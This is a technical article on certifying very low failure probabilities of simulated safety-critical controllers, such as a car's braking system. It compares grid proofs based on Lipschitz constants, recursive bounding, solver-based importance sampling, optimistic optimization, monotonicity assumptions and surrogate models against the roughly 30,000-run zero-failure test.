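| The 2022 linear sampler | Asymptotic interval | Its error bars also assume that the draws are close to independent |

Splitting with copied runs is the version that an engineer could apply to the braking controller. Its interval is reliable only when N is large enough for the first batch to contain every important cause that restarts can't create, and the engineer can't tell from the margins whether it does. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that neither splitting nor importance sampling guarantees a bound on the estimation error at a fixed N. They point to efficiency certificates as a way to add that guarantee, but these require further assumptions about where the failures lie.

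Splitting is still useful during development. It gives engineers many failing runs to study, and it can show, for example, that late braking on wet roads is ten times more common in one version of the controller than in the next. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is good enough for these uses.

Every method that estimates p here needs a simulator whose inputs occur as often as they do in reality. Plain simulation needs this too, but an engineer can replace it with real driving, which has the right distribution automatically. Real driving can't replace simulations that restart from a near miss with different noise, because an engineer can't return a real car and its surroundings to that exact moment. Scher and colleagues assume that the distribution of the inputs is known and leave finding it to other research. The lane-change study fixed the starting positions and the behaviour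 of other traffic, so its failure rates apply to one scene with a modelled LiDAR detector, not to lane changes in general.

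## Assumptions about the system that turn margins into valid bounds

The mixture argument shows that margins alone can't replace the zero-failure test when runs are random draws from one distribution. With a simulator, an engineer can instead choose the inputs of every run. Even then, margins can't replace the test unless the engineer also knows something about how the controller behaves between the chosen inputs.

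### Hiding a failure from a tester who chooses the inputs

Suppose two controllers are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same run. Their input space is split into 1/ε cells, each with probability ε under the operating conditions (10,000 cells for ε = 10⁻⁴). The first controller passes everywhere with a margin of 5 metres. The second does the same except in one randomly placed cell, where it always fails.

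A tester makes n queries, each a run on a chosen input, and may use earlier margins to choose the next input. Both controllers produce the same margins until a query lands in the bad cell, so until then the tester makes the same choices for both. The n queries reach at most n cells, so the probability of missing the bad cell, averaged over its possible positions, is at least 1 − nε.

If the cells are very slightly larger than ε, the second controller misses its target. A tester who always certifies the first controller will certify the second with probability at least 1 − nε, and this probability must not exceed δ. So n must be at least (1 − δ)/ε, which is 9,500 queries when δ = 0.05.

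That is about a third of the 29,956 random runs in the zero-failure test, but scattered failures remove this reduction. If the input space consists of a huge number of tiny cells, and each cell fails independently with probability just above ε, then the controller's failure probability is almost certainly just above ε too. Wherever the tester puts the n queries, they all pass with probability about (1 − ε)^n, the formula behind the zero-failure test.

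The margins don't help, because they stay at 5 metres right up to the edge of a failing cell. To certify a controller with fewer runs, an engineer has to rule out this kind of behaviour on other grounds.

### A cap on how fast the margin can change

If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, changing each input by at most r changes the margin by at most L × r. A run with margin m therefore rules out failure at every input within m/L of the tested one.

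If each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the input space is a unit cube with d dimensions. When L is 10 metres, a run with a margin above 1 metre rules out failure for every input within 0.1 of its own. Those inputs form a small cube with sides of 0.2, and five such cubes fit along each axis. If all 5^d runs in a grid, one at the centre of each small cube, have margins above 1 metre, no input in the unit cube can cause a failure.

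| Number of inputs | Runs in the grid | Random runs for p ≤ 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 29,956 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 29,956 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 29,956 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 29,956 |

The five inputs in the braking example are two starting speeds, the starting gap, the grip of the road and the leading car's braking. The grid would need about a tenth as many runs as random testing, and its result is stronger because it proves that p is zero, with no error rate, for every distribution of conditions within the cube. This proof depends on the size of the margin, since knowing only that a run passed would rule out failure at that input alone.

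This saving is easily lost, however. With five inputs, doubling L to 20 metres or halving the margins raises the number of runs needed from 3,125 to 100,000. Every random value the simulator draws also counts as an input. If it draws a new sensor error at each of 100 time steps, the cube has 105 dimensions and the grid needs about 10⁷³ runs.

### Bounding p when some inputs remain uncovered

A grid proof fails if even one region has margins that are too small. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, give an algorithm that still produces a bound in that case. In terms of margins, it works like this:

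1. Run the controller at the centre of a cube whose sides have length 2h.
2. If the margin is above Lh, mark the whole cube as safe. If it is below −Lh, mark the whole cube as failing.
3. Otherwise the cube is uncertain. Split it into 2^d smaller cubes and repeat.

At any stage, p is at least the total probability of the failing cubes, and at most that total plus the probability of the uncertain cubes. Calculating these bounds requires the input distribution but no further runs.

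In a one-input example with p = 2.08 × 10⁻³, eight evaluations give a lower bound of 1.3 × 10⁻³ and an upper bound of 3.5 × 10⁻³. (The paper prints the upper bound as 2.5 × 10⁻³, but it also gives the gap between the bounds as 2.2 × 10⁻³, which implies 3.5 × 10⁻³.) Eight random runs would almost certainly contain no failures, and would show only that p is below about 31%.

The gap between the bounds shrinks much more slowly as the number of inputs grows. Bernard and colleagues prove that, with n runs and d inputs, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(d−1)), provided that the inputs have a bounded density and margins close to zero are not too common. Halving the gap can therefore take twice as many runs with two inputs, but 32 times as many with six.

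They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate under the same assumptions, using a version of the hidden-cell argument. They start with a safe system whose margin falls to zero along one face of the cube, and divide the layer next to that face into 2n small cubes. After n queries, at least n of the small cubes are still untested, and each could contain a small region of failure. The margin there is already so low that it can cross zero without changing quickly, so a Lipschitz constant rules out the least where many inputs have margins near zero.

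The engineer can stop splitting while some cubes are still uncertain and test those with random runs. Suppose that no cubes are failing and the uncertain ones hold 1% of the probability. Then p ≤ 10⁻⁴ if at most 1% of runs inside the uncertain cubes fail, and 299 random runs there without a failure show this with 95% confidence. This finite-sample bound holds if L is correct. In general, showing p ≤ ε at this confidence takes about 3u/ε random runs without a failure, where u is the probability of the uncertain cubes.

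A computer proof can replace the Lipschitz constant. *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking* (Hansen, Wrage and colleagues, 2015) uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The solver checks whether any input in a region can cause a failure. If it proves that none can, the method discards the region. Otherwise the method splits the region and checks each part, up to a fixed depth. It then simulates random inputs from the regions that remain.

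In the paper's introductory example, an input is uniform between 0 and 10, and the system fails when the input is between 2.99 and 3.01 or between 6.99 and 7.01. Halving the range eight times would leave four pieces where the solver can't rule out failure. The input has about a 1.6% chance of falling in these pieces, and about a quarter of the runs inside them fail. If the solver runs out of time on a region, the method keeps that region, which requires extra runs but doesn't make the answer wrong.

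Hansen and colleagues needed over 600 times fewer simulations in some of their tests. The solver uses a description of the system, not just data from its runs, so the hidden-cell argument doesn't apply. The engineer has to supply that description in a form the solver can handle, which isn't currently possible for a large neural network in a realistic driving simulator.

### Optimistic optimization

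Importance sampling is another way to deal with partial coverage. Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues (2025) use it at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization*.

Optimistic optimization searches for the highest value of an unknown function by repeatedly splitting the input space into smaller cells. One version, DOO, uses a known limit on how fast the function changes to calculate the highest value each cell could contain, then splits the cell where that value is highest. Two other versions, SOO and SequOOL, don't need to know the limit. *Testing a Battery Management System via Criticality-Based Rare Event Simulation*, an earlier case study by Grujic, Henning and colleagues, used such searches to find critical cases for a battery charger. The DLR method also estimates p after the search.

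The method uses a small part of its runs for the search, which produces small cells where the danger is high and large cells elsewhere. It then draws the remaining runs from these cells, choosing cells with probabilities that differ by at most a factor of two. Most runs therefore land where the search made many small cells, and weighting the failing runs corrects the estimate of p for this imbalance.

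The method assumes that the system is deterministic, that the engineer knows the probability density of the inputs, and that a bounded danger score passes a known threshold exactly when the system violates its requirement. It doesn't assume a value for L. It uses a t distribution to calculate an approximate upper confidence limit from the mean and standard deviation of the weighted failures. Because the search only affects which inputs are run, this limit is asymptotic, unlike the bounds of Bernard and colleagues, which are certain.

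| Test | Inputs | Runs per estimate | Runs spent on the search | Repetitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra's Bird, a standard test function | 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | Smaller average error than plain simulation for p from 0.023 down to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 2 | 1,000 | 150 | 40 | Found failures every time, while most plain batches found none |
| The same with variable headway and braking limit | 4 | 1,000 | 150 | 20 | Lower median variance, but a higher mean variance because of one outlier |

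In the two-input driving test, the leading car's starting and final speeds varied, and a run failed if the following car came at least 12.75 metres closer than its target distance. One batch of 1,000 runs gave a 95% interval for the failure probability of 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.81 × 10⁻⁵. The upper end is just below 10⁻⁴, so the batch appears to support a claim that would take 29,956 random runs. But the interval is about as wide as 13 equally weighted failures would give, which is few for a method that relies on large samples.

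The method is also worse than plain simulation at finding a fault in a region that looks safe. Suppose the search ends with 100 cells, and one of them holds half the probability because every run there had a wide margin. Only about 1% of the remaining 850 runs will land in it. A hidden fault there with probability 10⁻⁴ has about a 0.2% chance of appearing, compared with 8% in 850 random runs. If it did appear, the failing run would have a weight of 50 and dominate the estimate. Something similar may have caused the outlier in the four-input test, which Henning-Günther and colleagues attribute to a general weakness of importance sampling.

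The assumption of determinism also excludes important failures. The simulated cruise control used the cars' true positions. The researchers left out radar noise because it would have made the runs unrepeatable, so their test couldn't include random missed detections. They name noisy systems as future work.

### Finding a value for L

Estimating L from the steepest slope between any two runs can only underestimate it. With two inputs, a square cell with probability 10⁻⁴ is 0.01 wide. If the margin falls from 5 metres at the edge to zero at the centre, a distance of 0.005, L must be at least 1,000 metres. But if no run lands in the cell, all the observed slopes may be close to zero.

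The estimate of L is therefore wrong in exactly the case the engineer wants to rule out. Multiplying it by a safety factor doesn't solve this, because the engineer can't tell from the runs how large the factor should be. A bound that uses such an L is a heuristic estimate, even if the rest of the calculation is rigorous. With six inputs, a cell with the same probability is about 0.22 wide, so an L of 46 metres is enough to hide a failure at its centre. An engineer who assumed an L of 10 metres could miss that failure if the true value were 4.6 times as large.

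A valid L has to come from the design. The feedback loop makes it harder to obtain than the STL formula does, because the loop's limits multiply at every time step, as they do for simulator errors. With the same growth by a factor of 1.1 per step, the limit over 100 steps is a factor of about 13,800. With an L of 13,800 metres and margins just above 1 metre, a grid over two inputs needs about 48 million runs. The true L may be far smaller, but a proof can use only the limit that the engineer can establish.

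Some controllers have no finite L. A detector might report a car only when a confidence score passes a threshold, so a tiny change in the car's position could delay braking by several camera frames. The battery charger studied by Grujic and colleagues pauses when the battery's temperature or voltage leaves the permitted range, and doesn't restart as soon as the value returns to the limit. Two almost identical air temperatures could lead to charging times that differ by the length of a pause. Yes-or-no predicates also make the margin jump, even if the controller responds smoothly.

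### Monotone failure regions

Jumps are harmless if the engineer can assume that harder conditions never turn a failure into a pass. *Accelerated Monte Carlo Estimation of Exceedance Probabilities Under Monotonicity Constraints* (Bousquet, 2010) formalizes a method that uses this property, called monotonicity. If a run passes, so does every input that is no harder in any respect, and if it fails, so does every input that is at least as hard in every respect. The probabilities of the regions known to pass and known to fail give guaranteed upper and lower bounds on p.

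This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the five braking conditions are independent, and the engineer ranks each from easiest to hardest. A single pass with every condition at its 99.998th percentile rules out failure in all cases where no condition is harder than that. Those cases have a total probability of 0.99998⁵, or 99.99%, so one run is enough to prove that p ≤ 10⁻⁴.

If the controller fails that run, the engineer has to trace the boundary between passing and failing, and the upper bound may stay far above p for a long time. Bousquet's 2010 paper therefore adds a statistical estimate from random runs in the undecided region, but the error formula for this estimate is asymptotic. Calculating the exact probability of the cleared region takes a lot of computation with more than four or five inputs, although an engineer can approximate it by sampling inputs without running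 the controller.

The saving comes entirely from monotonicity. Margins don't contribute to it, because the method uses only whether each run passed. Monotonicity is plausible for braking because higher speed and lower grip both lengthen the stopping distance.

A neural controller may still break the rule. Hard braking by the leading car could trigger an emergency response that gentle braking does not. A larger starting gap leaves more room to stop but also makes the leading car smaller in the camera image. Other inputs, such as the shape of the leading vehicle, have no natural order from easy to hard.

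A single failure under easier conditions than a passing run disproves monotonicity, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it. An isolated failing cell among easy conditions is as hard to find in a test of monotonicity as in a search for failures.

### Efficiency certificates

Importance sampling can use far fewer runs than counting, but an engineer needs to know when its estimates are reliable. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief et al., 2021) uses an efficiency certificate. An estimator has one if the number of runs it needs to reach a chosen relative error and confidence grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the rare event. If p falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, such an estimator needs about twice as many runs, while counting needs 10,000 times as many.

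An importance sampler without a certificate can provably underestimate p badly while its own error estimate looks fine. Suppose a controller has one normally distributed input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fails when the input is above 4 or below −3.5. An engineer who knows only about the failures above 4 shifts the sampling distribution to centre on 4. The estimate settles near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the true p is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The chance of drawing an input below −3.5 is only about 3 in 100 trillion per run, so more runs make the wrong estimate look more precise.

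A relaxed certificate protects only against underestimating the failure probability p, which is enough for a safety claim. To get one, Arief and colleagues use an initial set of runs to train a neural network that separates failing inputs from passing ones. They then enlarge the predicted failure region until it must contain every real failure. This step assumes monotonicity, because without it a passing run shows only that its own input is safe. Finally, they use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the enlarged region, with extra samples around its most probable points.

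The last stage needs no new runs of the controller, because it counts how often sampled inputs land in the enlarged region. If that region is much too large, the bound is loose but still safe. The paper also tests a variant that counts only real failures, but it has no certificate.

In one test, a car-following problem with 15 inputs, the evidence for monotonicity comes from sampled slices of the input space. These slices can show that the main trend is right, but they leave most of the space unexamined. The certificate describes how the number of runs grows as failures become rarer, but it doesn't by itself show that a particular number is enough for a particular controller.

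### Surrogate models of the margin

A surrogate is a fast model that predicts the result of a slow simulation. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which models the unknown margin function as a random draw from a family of functions. After some runs of the simulation, it gives a predicted margin and a standard deviation for every untested input. Both depend on the engineer's choice of correlation function, which sets how similar the margins at nearby inputs should be.

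Suppose all the runs around an untested input had margins near 5 metres, so the model predicts a margin of 5 metres there, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The model then gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ at that input. No set of tests could justify such a number. It comes from the assumption that the margin varies smoothly, and a hidden failing cell would not change it until a run landed inside the cell.

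If the engineer trusts the surrogate to stand in for the system, the bound holds only if the surrogate is right. A million surrogate runs without a failure show that the surrogate rarely fails, but the evidence about the controller is still limited to the real runs used to build the surrogate. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews these methods for industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It argues that convergence to p in very large samples is too weak for certification, and calls for bounds that hold for an achievable number of runs.

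Some Gaussian-process methods aim to be cautious by looking for a set of inputs that are all safe with high probability under the model. One such method needed about 200 real runs for an industrial problem with only two inputs. Bousquet notes that the result still depends on choosing the right process. Geometric assumptions such as monotonicity can give bounds that hold with certainty, but the review calls these assumptions "difficult to check by nature".

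Using the surrogate only to choose or reweight real runs avoids this dependence, but it also removes most of the saving in runs for a safety claim. Suppose the surrogate marks 1% of the probability as risky and the rest as safe. An engineer who doesn't trust this division must also test the part marked as safe. Showing that this part contributes at most 10⁻⁴ to p takes about 29,700 random runs, in addition to any runs in the risky part. The surrogate can still find failures sooner and make an estimate of p more precise when most failures are where it predicts.

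If the surrogate has a proven error limit, the engineer has a better option, which is to apply the same margin buffer used for simulator errors. If every predicted margin in 29,956 surrogate runs is at least as large as the limit, the engineer can certify the controller with no real runs beyond those used to build the surrogate. Reduced-order models, which simplify the simulator's own equations, sometimes come with such limits. Bousquet suggests that researchers have rarely used these limits for failure probabilities because the models usually represent regular behaviour rather than extremes.

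### Who can check the assumptions, and at what cost

| Assumption | Who could check it | How | Does checking cost less than the runs it saves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin has a known L | Control engineers with access to the network's weights and the vehicle's equations | Calculate a limit for each component and combine them around the loop | Often, for a small, smooth controller with few inputs. Large perception networks may have no usable L |
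| The solver's model matches the system | Software verification specialists | Translate the code and physics, then compare the translation with the simulator | Yes in some of Hansen and colleagues' tests, but the translation may be impossible for a large network |
| Harder conditions never help | Vehicle engineers for the physics, and network verification specialists for the controller | Derive it from the equations, or design the controller to guarantee it | Yes for a simple braking rule. Checking a black-box network by random tests saves nothing |
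| The search or surrogate has found every important region of failure | Nobody, from the chosen runs alone | Random runs outside the known regions | No, since this takes about as many runs as the zero-failure test |
| The Gaussian process describes the margin correctly | Statisticians, for ordinary conditions | Compare its predictions with new real runs | Not at 10⁻⁴, where a check without further assumptions needs about 30,000 runs |
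| The system is deterministic | The simulator's developers | Inspect the sources of randomness and repeat some runs | Yes, but making a noisy system deterministic may remove real failures |

The calculations for L and monotonicity become more realistic if the engineer separates braking from perception. Suppose control engineers prove that the car always keeps its 2-metre gap when every perceived position is within half a metre of the true one. A run can then fail only if a perceived position is ever off by more than half a metre. To certify p ≤ 10⁻⁴, the engineer still needs 29,956 independent runs without such an error.

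If perception errors don't depend on how the car brakes, the engineer can use recorded drives with independently measured positions instead of new simulations of the whole system. This doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, but it can make each one easier to obtain. But in a closed loop, braking changes what the camera sees next, so the engineer has to check that the recordings include the views the new controller would produce.
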